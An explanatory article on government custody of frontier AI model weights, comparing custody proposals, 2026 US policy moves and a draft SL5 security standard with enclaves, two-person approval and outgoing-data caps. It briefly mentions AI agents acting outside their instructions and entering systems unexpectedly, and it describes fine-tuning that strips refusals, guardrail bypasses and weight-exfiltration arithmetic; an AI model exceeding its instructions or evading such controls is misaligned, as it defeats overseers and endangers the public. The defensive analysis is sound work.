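# Government custody of frontier AI model weights and safety tooling

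## What is held, who holds it and who runs the system

Government custody of frontier AI means that a public body keeps control of a sensitive part of an AI system while a private firm continues to run the rest. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which in the United States come mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The sensitive part may be the trained model itself, the key to an encrypted copy, or knowledge about what makes the model dangerous.

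In a simple version of government custody, a company sells access to a model over the internet. It rents the computers, answers the customers and repairs what breaks, but the model is stored on its disks as an encrypted file, and a security agency holds the key. Whenever the company starts a new machine, or restarts one after a fault, it has to request the key. If the agency agrees, the machine decrypts the file into its memory and starts serving customers. If the agency refuses, or its key server is down, the machine cannot run the model.

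*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for an international system that could pause AI development, describes a similar scheme called "model locking". Chips would encrypt the model during training. Researchers at the developer could still train and test it, but a regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators would issue the key for deployment. The paper acknowledges that the lock would not stop the developer from misusing the model on its own premises.

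### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and safeguards

A large language model is a long calculation. Software turns a user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them against billions of stored numbers, called weights, to produce a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over a vast body of examples, until the predictions improve. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. The resulting weights are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file has the same model as its owner, and the theft can go unnoticed because the owner still has the original.

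Inference is running the finished model. A computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to calculate a response to each request. When a person types a question into a chatbot, inference happens on someone else's computer, and the person receives only the answer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, so it requires direct access to them.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access rules that limit what users can get from a model. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Others are part of the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Gekker and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on relatively few examples removed these refusals and left the model's abilities intact. The weights are therefore much more useful to an attacker than access to the service, where a clever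 prompt may occasionally extract a harmful answer. Someone who steals the weights can make a permanently unguarded copy and share it.

### Ownership, custody, operation and authority

People often run together four different roles when they talk about a government "controlling" AI.

Ownership is legal title to the model, or to the firm that has the title. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, relays reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the American government a 5 percent stake. A government with such a stake would share in the profits, but it would not hold any weights or run any servers as a result.

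Custody is physical or cryptographic control, which means the custodian has the disk or the key and can refuse to release it. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, became a custodian in 2025 when it received a copy of OpenAI's o3 model, which OpenAI still owned. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong, describes an OpenAI representative arriving in May of that year with armed security and the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. By late August, the laboratory's Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

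Operation is the daily work of starting machines, serving users and fixing faults. The operator need not be the developer, and several organisations can share the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* named Microsoft as the company's partner in the Venado installation, on a machine that scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share. Cloud companies run models commercially for developers who want to keep the weights secret.

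Authority is the power to approve or stop use, and a government can exercise it without a copy of the weights. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to Fable 5, the public version of the firm's most powerful model, after reports that users could get past its guardrails. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, a legal commentary, and Anthropic responded by disabling access to the most powerful version of Fable.

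A developer could own a model while a security agency holds the key, a cloud company runs the machines and a commerce ministry has the power to order the service off. The most important distinction is between custody and authority. Authority depends on the operator's obedience. Anthropic complied because refusing had legal consequences, but a firm that ignored the order would still have had a working model. A custodian who withholds a key relies much less on the operator's compliance, but the operator then also depends on the custodian for its lawful and urgent needs.

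### Five things a custodian could hold

How much the operator loses depends on what the custodian keeps.

- Weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for very high levels of protection, lists training, inference, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings among the jobs that require direct access to weights. An operator without them can still run the website, the billing and the surrounding software, and can forward requests to machines that the custodian guards, such as those in a weight enclave (an isolated network in one building).
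- Decryption keys. The operator can store, copy and move the encrypted file, and in a simple scheme a machine that has already loaded the model can go on serving it until somebody switches it off. It cannot start a fresh copy.
- Dangerous capabilities. A custodian could keep the version of a model that can, say, break into computer networks, and leave the operator a version without that skill. The operator can still do most ordinary business. It loses some defensive work as well, because finding a software flaw in order to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it in order to attack.
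- Tests and thresholds. The operator can train, run and release its model, subject to whatever the law requires, and can test it by its own methods. It cannot predict which side of a secret line the model will fall on, or check the verdict afterwards.
- Hazard knowledge. A filter that blocks questions about weapons design has to distinguish the details that matter from the ones in any textbook, and some of that knowledge is secret. An operator without it can install a filter that somebody else built. It will struggle to tell what the filter misses, and it cannot safely repair the filter alone.

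Losing the weights or the keys can halt the service. Without the tests or the hazard knowledge, the service runs normally until something goes wrong that the operator's own staff cannot diagnose. In both cases, the arrangement works until the operator urgently needs what it lacks, which was also a problem with civilian custody of American nuclear weapons after 1947.

### The reasons for separation

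The risk of theft by foreign states is the reason for government custody that bears most directly on weights. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI laboratories face state attackers that no single company can handle, and that a successful thief could skip years of research. A public body may be able to supply guards, vetted staff and intelligence about attackers that a company cannot buy. It is a separate question whether that body needs to hold the weights itself or can lend this help to the firm, and much of their agenda consists of such help.

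Misuse is a wider worry, since the culprit may be a paying customer, an employee or the firm itself. Custody of the weights prevents unguarded copies, but it does not stop a customer without access to the weights from getting a harmful answer from a properly guarded model. A single stray copy also defeats efforts to monitor inference because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes, every instance of inference has to be monitored. The paper suggests confining the weights to a few data centres whose security another party can verify.

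A firm can also decide on its own to release a model, and if it publishes the weights, the release is in practice irreversible. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. A lock or an approval rule therefore has to apply before publication, and custody makes sense only for models whose weights remain closed.

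The remaining reason is that a firm that stands to earn billions from a launch is a poor sole judge of whether the launch is safe. Gekker and colleagues call for independent checks, citing cases in aviation, nuclear regulation and financial auditing where written rules failed without them. Some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments. They disclose this interest, and RAND's outside reviewers had instructions to look for it. Their argument is still reasonable, but it supports independent testers with good access to the model and does not by itself justify government custody of the weights.

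However, there is a danger that the custodian becomes too powerful. The government could use a key meant for stopping a reckless company to stop one that has annoyed it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that states will move to control frontier AI and considers the security risks real, but warns that blind trust in the process would leave the technology with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

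### A loaded model is an exposed model

Encryption protects a file while it is not in use. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted file format for language models. An attacker who has the whole file can copy and inspect it, but should be unable to recover the weights or run the model without the key. The design assumes a trustworthy service that hands out keys, and does not address how to protect that service.

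To run the model, the operator's machine must decrypt the weights and load them into memory. On a conventional computer, whoever controls the operating system can then read the weights from memory and save them. An operator who does this has an unencrypted copy and no longer needs the custodian's key.

A custodian can respond by running the model on its own machines, but it then takes over much of the operator's job. It can trust the operator, but that largely defeats the purpose of having a separate custodian. Or it can rely on hardware protections. The most mature of these, confidential computing, runs the model in a sealed-off region of the processor, encrypts the working memory, and uses attestation (cryptographic proof from the chip of its identity and software) so that the custodian can check the machine before releasing a key. Gekker and colleagues consider this valuable but insufficient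 against the strongest states, because even the best deployments depend on dozens of components and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

Their more ambitious candidate is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, run the model inside and release only its outputs. Nobody has built one. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance that could withstand a state, and expect the complete device to be several years from production. Even a perfect device would leak some information, because an attacker could train an imitation of the model on its outputs. Someone must also generate, hold and replace the keys, and Gekker and colleagues treat the choice of who does this as a matter of policy as well as engineering.

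### The position in late 2026

During 2026 the American government gained a large say in the testing, early access and release of models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme of early government access, and said it created no mandatory licence. The arrangement soon looked less voluntary in practice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later that month, it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concludes from this episode and the Fable directive that licensing now exists in practice. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but the account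 of the government's request comes from OpenAI itself. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government now also decides which outside organisations may use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, though the White House calls participation voluntary.

All of these measures give the government authority, but few clearly give it custody. The June order provides for government "access" to models and leaves open whether that means sending queries or receiving a copy of the weights. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework that fills in the details was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not check it for terms on custody. The Justice Department announced a new task force on "super intelligence" on 5 November. The six functions listed in National Law Review's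 *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* concern investigations, enforcement priorities and legal guidance, and none involves holding weights.

No American arrangement made public in 2025 or 2026 appears to give a government the only usable copy of a commercial frontier model. The closest case is Los Alamos, but its copy of o3 was not the only one. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because a secret arrangement would not appear in press releases. A version that a firm fine-tuned on classified data might well exist only on a government network, and the government would then be the sole holder of that version, though not of the original model. The question remains open for China.

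## Proposals for a public custodian of model weights

Since 2023, several writers have proposed ending private companies' sole control of the most advanced AI models. Most draw on the history of the atomic bomb, but they differ over how much the companies would lose. Each plan can be described by who stores the weights, who runs the model, who authorises its use, and what the companies keep.

### A national project with firms as contractors

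The best-known case for a national project is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the American government will take charge of frontier development by 2027 or 2028, once officials realise that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) is close. This is mainly a forecast, but he also argues that no other option is sane.

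He expects the government to work with the AI companies much as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and doesn't think it has to buy them. The arrangement might be a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government, which the laboratories would join more or less voluntarily. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and the government would eventually guard the data centres. Decisions about use would go up a government chain of command, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Military uses would stay with the government. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could develop civilian products privately, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

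The weights would presumably sit inside the secure site, but he leaves the legal and organisational details, including who would control the disks, for "another day". His nuclear comparison shows why this gap matters. He points out in a footnote that American companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. The laboratories' researchers, however, would work with the finished model every day, and he admits that his project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. This is a form of shared custody in which the people who need the weights would be in the same building as them, so the operator would rarely have to ask a separate body for them.

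*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and that the stakes are too high for this to continue. It also describes growing calls for the government to help secure frontier research, up to a "Manhattan Project" of the kind that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024. Under the most limited arrangements, officials would help a company guard its own data centre, and the company would keep its weights. A public body would hold the weights only under arrangements closer to a Manhattan Project.

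Outsiders can't verify the claim about penetration by spies. If it is true, a merged project that moved the same researchers into a government building would bring the spies in too, so vetting the researchers would matter more than changing the custodian.

### One international laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility, run by a group of governments, as the only place in the world where anyone may conduct advanced AI research beyond a defined level of capability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Everyone else would face a global ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. To enforce the ban, member states would have to track the specialised chips that companies can currently buy almost freely.

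*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that adopts the same proposal, describes the facility's security: closed premises, an isolated network, staff clearances, regular tests for weaknesses and strict access rules. The consortium would also be responsible for distributing the benefits of safe systems around the world.

The consortium would therefore be both developer and custodian. There would be no private operators at the frontier to depend on it, which would remove the conflict between custodian and operator. Companies could still build and sell anything below the limit, but the arrangement would badly hurt firms whose whole business is the frontier.

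Two practical problems remain. A ban on new training runs does not by itself give the consortium the models that companies have already trained, so handing over existing weights would need separate rules. Computing power is also only a proxy for danger. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, a firm could legally train a model that was meant to be reserved for the consortium, and the members would have to keep lowering the limit and enforcing it on smaller and more numerous machines.

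### An alliance with national operators

The clearest treatment of who would hold copies comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of theft. He proposes a partnership between the American government, allied democracies and Western companies, and compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a private contractor leads the work and allied countries get access according to what they contribute. (He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.)

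The partnership would start with a pilot. Governments would commit money in advance to buy the next generation of chips, and the partnership would use them to build a data centre and train one frontier model. If the pilot succeeded, the partnership would repeat the process on a larger scale and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Under Belfield's proposal, companies could still train their own frontier models, but chipmakers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, until the next generation arrived. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run their physical, computer and personnel security. He expects the American government to make the main decisions and consult the other members.

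He considers two ways of giving people access to the model once it exists. In the first, the partnership keeps the weights and runs the model itself, and users in every member country send requests through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). In the second, the partnership sends the weights over a secure channel to a licensed company or agency in each country, which can fine-tune the model for local purposes and sell access there.

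Central access is safer because there are fewer copies to steal and fewer people who can remove the safeguards. But a single fault or refusal could cut off every country at once, and a national operator with a local problem could do little except report it. Licensed operators could respond faster and make their own repairs, but each would need its own security, and a thief could target whichever operator was least secure.

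Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under international inspection. An international agency would similarly check that the licensed operators had not copied the model or fine-tuned it to do something dangerous. Models would be much harder to inspect than nuclear fuel, however. Inspectors can weigh fuel to detect whether any is missing, but an operator could secretly copy a model and still have the original. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the computers and the outgoing data.

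Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, is a different precedent. Belfield mentions it only in passing, but Forethought, a research organisation, proposed it as a template for AI in 2025. Intelsat's members owned the satellites jointly, and their votes depended on how much they had invested. An American company, Comsat, managed the network, while national telecommunications operators owned the ground stations. This arrangement quite closely resembles central access to a model, where countries share the valuable machine and each runs the equipment that connects to it. It is a poor guide to distributing the weights, because owning a ground station did not let anyone copy the satellite. Voting shares also don't determine who physically holds the weights when members disagree, only who makes decisions.

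| Proposal | Who stores the weights | Who runs the model | Who authorises use | What firms keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | A merged project at a secure site; exact holder unsettled | Company researchers under government security | A government chain of command | Contracts at first, civilian products later |
| MAGIC | The multinational consortium | The consortium | Its member governments | Models below the computing limit |
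| Allied partnership, central access | The partnership, in the United States | The partnership | Mainly the American government | A share of the work and profits, plus services built on the model |
| Allied partnership, licensed copies | The partnership and one or more licensed operators per country | The licensed operators | The American government for the main decisions; operators within their licences | The same, and a copy of the weights for any firm with a licence |

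### Equity stakes and nationalisation

Much of the discussion in 2026 was about ownership, including reported talks over a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI. Such a stake would bring the government money but not custody of model weights, and it would usually be too small to stop a product launch.

A stake could even make the government a worse custodian. If it held both the shares and the weights, it would earn money from the releases it was supposed to judge. Governments already profit from successful companies through taxes, so a 5 percent stake would change their incentives only slightly, but a 50 percent stake would change them much more.

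Nationalising an AI company would transfer ownership of its weights but not necessarily custody. Immediately after the purchase, the same engineers would still have access to the weights through the same rented servers. To gain custody, the government would have to move the files or take over the access controls. A government can also have custody without ownership, as with the copy of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos.

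Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely in the United States. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political resistance. The technology sector makes up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, so cutting the companies off from AI profits could damage the whole stock market. For decades, the American government has also had little interest or practice in running large state enterprises. He prefers a partnership because companies that can still make money are likely to cooperate.

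His objections are to public ownership, but some also apply to custody, which avoids the purchase price of nationalisation but not all of the cost. A firm is worth less if its most valuable asset is in a vault it can't open than if the asset is on its own servers. Investors would want to know in advance when the custodian could refuse access, and might demand compensation when it did.

### The case for a public custodian

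Security is a strong argument for public custody. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government assistance, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Belfield partly explains why. Protection against states would involve vetting employees' finances and foreign relatives, banning personal phones and ordinary office software, and moving staff into cramped, windowless rooms. In the United States, a private company may not exclude non-citizens from such work unless the government requires it. A company that imposed the other rules alone would probably lose researchers to its rivals, and only a government can make every firm adopt them together.

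Opponents can accept all of this and still want the firm to keep the weights. Governments also have a mixed record of keeping secrets. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship, passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, and that several Americans also spied for the Soviets. Aschenbrenner would reply that private laboratories are so far behind on security that even an imperfect government site would be a large improvement, and that no company can defend a data centre against a physical attack by another state. He is probably right on both points. They justify a government role in security, but they support government custody only if the firm or its staff are part of the threat.

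The argument from public authority rests on that possibility. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence is as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, no chief executive should command it, just as none commands nuclear missiles. He considers it plausible that the head of a private laboratory could use such a system to overthrow the government. He writes that elected governments, courts and armies have centuries of experience in restraining power, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

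A government can have authority over a model without custody of it, as the Fable order of June 2026 showed. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it shut out Americans as well, according to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a report on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. The order also concerned a product that the company offered openly. An executive who intended to misuse a model in secret would not wait for an order, so custody would help in that case where a legal command would not.

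A public custodian would help only if it also controlled how people used the weights inside the secure site. A body that only stored a backup copy would provide no protection. Aschenbrenner's national project brings the companies' researchers in with the model, so it would need rules that stop any one of them from using the model alone.

### The case against

Some people who propose public custody also give reasons to think it would slow progress. Belfield expects strict security to hurt recruitment and slow research, and says that a partnership would be more bureaucratic than a market. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would manage AI competently, and recounts how badly the American government handled the early work on the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi, one of the leading physicists, waited months for $6,000, and for much of 1941 officials ignored a British report that a bomb was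 possible.

Aschenbrenner and Belfield both think that a public project could still stay ahead of foreign rivals. Aschenbrenner argues that speed is worthless if China can steal the results immediately. Belfield argues that the United States and its allies together control most of the supply of advanced chips and talent, which would give a joint project a clear lead and enough time for careful testing. These arguments are less helpful on service outages, which customers would have to endure while a cleared engineer travels to the only building where the model may be inspected.

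David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, argues that government control of AI would be politicised. In a podcast released on 7 November and quoted by Freedom Bunker, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department with the power to approve frontier models. He expected its officials to hold up releases until companies dealt with "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought", as he says the government pressed social media companies to do during the pandemic. His co-host had raised the possibility that only the government would be allowed to use the most powerful tools, but Sacks thought things would not go that far.

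This is a forecast about his political opponents, and the bills under discussion when he spoke dealt with testing, liability and the power to block or shut down models. The underlying worry is still reasonable, and it applies more strongly to custody than to the approval rule he had in mind. A company that is refused approval can keep its model while it challenges the decision in court, but if the custodian has the only copy, the company has nothing to run while it waits. The worry also applies to both parties, since the Trump administration forced Fable offline in June and Sacks publicly defended the administration's position the next day.

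Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. Belfield puts more trust in having several governments and companies take part. The project would have to explain its decisions to them, a single leader would find it harder to misuse the model in secret, and members who objected could leave.

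The rest of his plan weakens the threat to leave. The data centres would be on American soil under American guard, so a country that left under central access would lose the model and could take no weights with it. It could withhold money, chips or researchers from the next round, which would give the Netherlands or Taiwan real leverage but give little to a country that only buys access. Licensed copies would put members in a stronger position but create more places from which somebody could steal the weights. Splitting the keys among several holders is another way to limit a single government's control.

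Opponents also fear the loss of competition. Belfield concedes that his partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, which would concentrate power and discourage different approaches. He answers that rising costs are already pushing everyone else out, so the realistic alternative to one public project is a handful of giant companies. But with a single secret project, customers who lost access to a model could not switch to another, and researchers could not compare a suspicious result with a rival's system, as they can with four developers. Belfield himself blames secrecy for the American "bomber gap" and "missile gap" panics of the Cold War, which encouraged arms racing. He suggests open internal debate, protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts.

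He also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The national project comes first for security, and the private one for feasibility. The allied project comes first on the other five, which include safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The ranks are his own judgments and don't show how large the differences are. But they show that even a supporter of the allied plan expects to give up some security in return for political advantages.

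### The Super Intelligence Force

Aschenbrenner expected serious talk of an AI Manhattan Project in Washington around 2026 or 2027. On 4 October 2026, Trump established something much smaller, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it can't itself order a company to hand over anything.

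At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last phrase could include custody of weights, but it could equally mean keeping AI agents from acting outside their instructions, which was the government's more immediate concern after several incidents that summer. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House's account of the meeting mentioned early warnings from laboratories about breaches and other problems, but no discussion of new laws or rules.

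Sacks is leading the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, which carried a Reuters report of Clayton's remarks. He is an unlikely advocate of a public custodian. He has warned about a federal AI department and told CBS News that fears of harm from AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also co-chairs the advisory council. Its members include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Particle.news' *Trump Names 13 Tech Leaders to PCAST to Advise on AI*. Both of their companies would have an interest in the study's outcome.

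Other members of the task force have put responsibility on the companies. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The task force was also considering mandatory incident reports. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, wanted the government to verify firms' safety claims independently but opposed a general slowdown because rivals abroad would continue. Custody would complicate this approach, because a company could reasonably refuse blame for a failure it might have fixed if the government had given it access to the weights.

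The task force has 120 days to finish its work, but accounts differ on when the period began. MeriTalk links the 120 days to the task force's founding on 4 October, which would put the deadline on 1 February 2027. Gold counts from the adoption of the charter, which gives 12 February.

By early December, the risk study did not appear to be public. On 3 December, officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for carrying out the voluntary accord that six companies had signed with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), another Reuters report, lists the resulting deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected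 ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. None of these steps would transfer custody of model weights from the companies.

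## Keeping weights in a guarded facility that firms use remotely

One way to hold a model's weights in custody while still letting the operator use the model is to keep them in a guarded building with the chips that run them. The weights stay inside, and people elsewhere send in requests and programs and get back answers.

How secure the facility must be depends on who might try to steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, set out the usual scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states. Level 5, or SL5, should stop those states even when they make the theft a top priority.

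The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026 as draft version 0.1, sets out what the highest security level would require. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit group that consulted security staff from AI companies, data centres and government. The standard is meant to counter an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because the task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is a plan, and there is no public record yet of researchers working under it.

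### A network inside a network

The draft describes two layers of isolation. The outer layer is an air-gapped private network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still span several sites, so researchers in a San Francisco office could use it to reach a data centre in another state over an encrypted link. Each link needs two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

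An engineer could work hundreds of miles from the weights, but not from home, because the office has to be almost as secure as the data centre. Any room with access to the network must follow the construction rules for American intelligence agencies' secure rooms, with shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. Only people with the highest level of clearance may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

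The inner layer consists of the weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave must fit inside a single building and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. Everything else stays in the outer network, including less dangerous models and the experiments that AI systems design and run.

The design has two layers because research involves a lot of untested code. Researchers, or the models themselves, can try out this code in confined environments on the outer network. If untested code could run as freely next to the weights, a single malicious program could copy them.

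### Signed code and two-person approval

Inside an enclave, the chips run only code that someone has tested, approved and signed. The chip checks the cryptographic signature before it runs a program, so an intruder who takes over the server still can't run his own. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so an engineer can't log in and experiment to find out why the model is misbehaving. She has to write a diagnostic program outside, get it tested and signed, and wait for the results.

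Signatures alone don't solve the problem, because operations that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, one approved program might read a block of weights into memory, and another might send blocks of memory to a user. The task force calls this a composition attack and suggests two defences. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or run only larger bundles that reviewers have checked as a whole. Current commercial chips lack such protection. The memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depends on the server's main processor, and the makers' security promises don't cover physical attacks. New features take years to design into a chip, so laboratories would have to press the manufacturers for them well in advance.

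The draft also calls for dual authorisation, meaning that two people must approve a sensitive action. Each firm decides which actions need it, but for operations on the weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with the highest clearance. This makes it harder for a single spy to steal the model.

It also slows emergency repairs. Under the general US government standard that the draft builds on, organisations should consider this risk where public safety may require an immediate response, but the draft adds no emergency procedure of its own. In a single firm, a manager can call in two custodians at night. If a government agency owned the enclave, the firm would have to wait for people it doesn't employ, including the reviewers who must sign the repair.

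The encrypted links create a similar problem. They are supposed to "fail closed", so that a broken device cuts the connection instead of letting unencrypted data through. With two devices in a row, a fault in either would cut off the remote office. The task force lists backup arrangements for these devices among its open questions.

### The cap on outgoing data

Signatures and approvals can fail, so the draft adds a cruder barrier, hardware at the edge of the enclave that limits how much data can leave per second. The limit applies to all outgoing data, so it works even if nobody notices the theft. It can let answers through while slowing theft of the weights because a long answer takes up a few thousand bytes, while a frontier model's weights may take up a trillion.

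The draft doesn't set a figure for the limit, which depends on the model's size and on how long the defenders want a theft to take. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has one trillion parameters (individual weights), each taking up one byte, or eight bits. The model is then 8 × 10^12 bits. If the enclave can send out one megabit (10^6 bits) per second, copying the model takes 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days.

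The same link has to carry the model's answers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 32 bits per token, a link of one megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. That is enough to send about 600 users 50 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people read. A research laboratory could manage with this, especially since many of its users would be reading or thinking at any moment.

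A popular commercial service could not run under a tight limit on outgoing data. To send out one million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 users receiving 50 tokens a second each, the enclave would need a limit of 32 megabits per second. A thief who used the whole link could then copy the model in under three days.

| Limit on outgoing data | Tokens per second | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|---|
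| 1 Mbit/s | About 31,000 | About 93 days |
| 3.2 Mbit/s | 100,000 | About 29 days |
| 32 Mbit/s | 1 million | Under 3 days |

No limit avoids this trade-off. The example model's weights contain as much data as 250 billion tokens, so a link that can carry that many tokens in three days can also carry the weights in three days. A thief would usually have less than the whole link, because using all of it would stop legitimate answers and somebody would notice. If he could use a tenth of the link unnoticed, the theft would take about two and a half years under the lowest limit in the table and about a month under the highest.

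Other assumptions would change these figures. An operator could nearly halve the bandwidth it needs by sending each token in 18 bits, enough for a vocabulary of about 260,000. But a thief could also halve the copying time by storing each weight in four bits, which would probably make the stolen model only a little worse. Smaller models are harder to protect. A thief could copy one with 100 billion parameters over the one-megabit link in about nine days.

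The cap therefore suits internal research much better than mass service. This fits the draft's main purpose of protecting a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. The task force expects such a laboratory to get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. The air gap already rules out ordinary customers, since nobody can reach the network from the internet. A firm that wanted to serve the public from a weight enclave would have to remove the air gap as well as raise the cap.

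### When the outputs are too large

The task force says the cap assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. If it isn't, the firm needs "alternative controls", which the draft does not describe, though it does suggest several ways to keep the outputs small.

One option is to move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. A program that reads millions of the model's answers and calculates a score could run next to the model and send out only the score. This saves bandwidth, but it puts more software in an enclave that is supposed to contain as little as possible, and somebody has to test and sign all of it.

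The enclave could also shorten its outputs by deleting the long chain of reasoning that many models write before they answer. If nine out of ten tokens were reasoning, a service that produced a million tokens a second would need to send out only 100,000, and copying the model would take 29 days instead of three. But researchers outside would lose text that could help them find out why an answer was wrong. To study that text, they would have to use up bandwidth or send in an approved program.

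The last suggestion is to have the protected model write only a general plan for an experiment. A less capable model in the outer network would then fill in the details and write the code. This would work best where the plan is the hard part. If the detailed code also needs the protected model, the results will be worse or the savings will disappear.

Even with these measures, a rival can use the model's outputs for distillation, which means training another model to imitate it, so the task force counts outputs among the assets that need protection. Leaking the weights over the one-megabit link would take three months, but the link can carry 2.7 billion tokens of answers every day. A cap therefore slows the collection of training material without preventing it. Deleting the reasoning also helps, since a rival learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer.

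In the draft's design, the outputs stay on the isolated network, so a spy would first have to get them out. A commercial service sends its outputs to any paying customer, so the custodian or the operator would have to watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk.

### Training in more than one building

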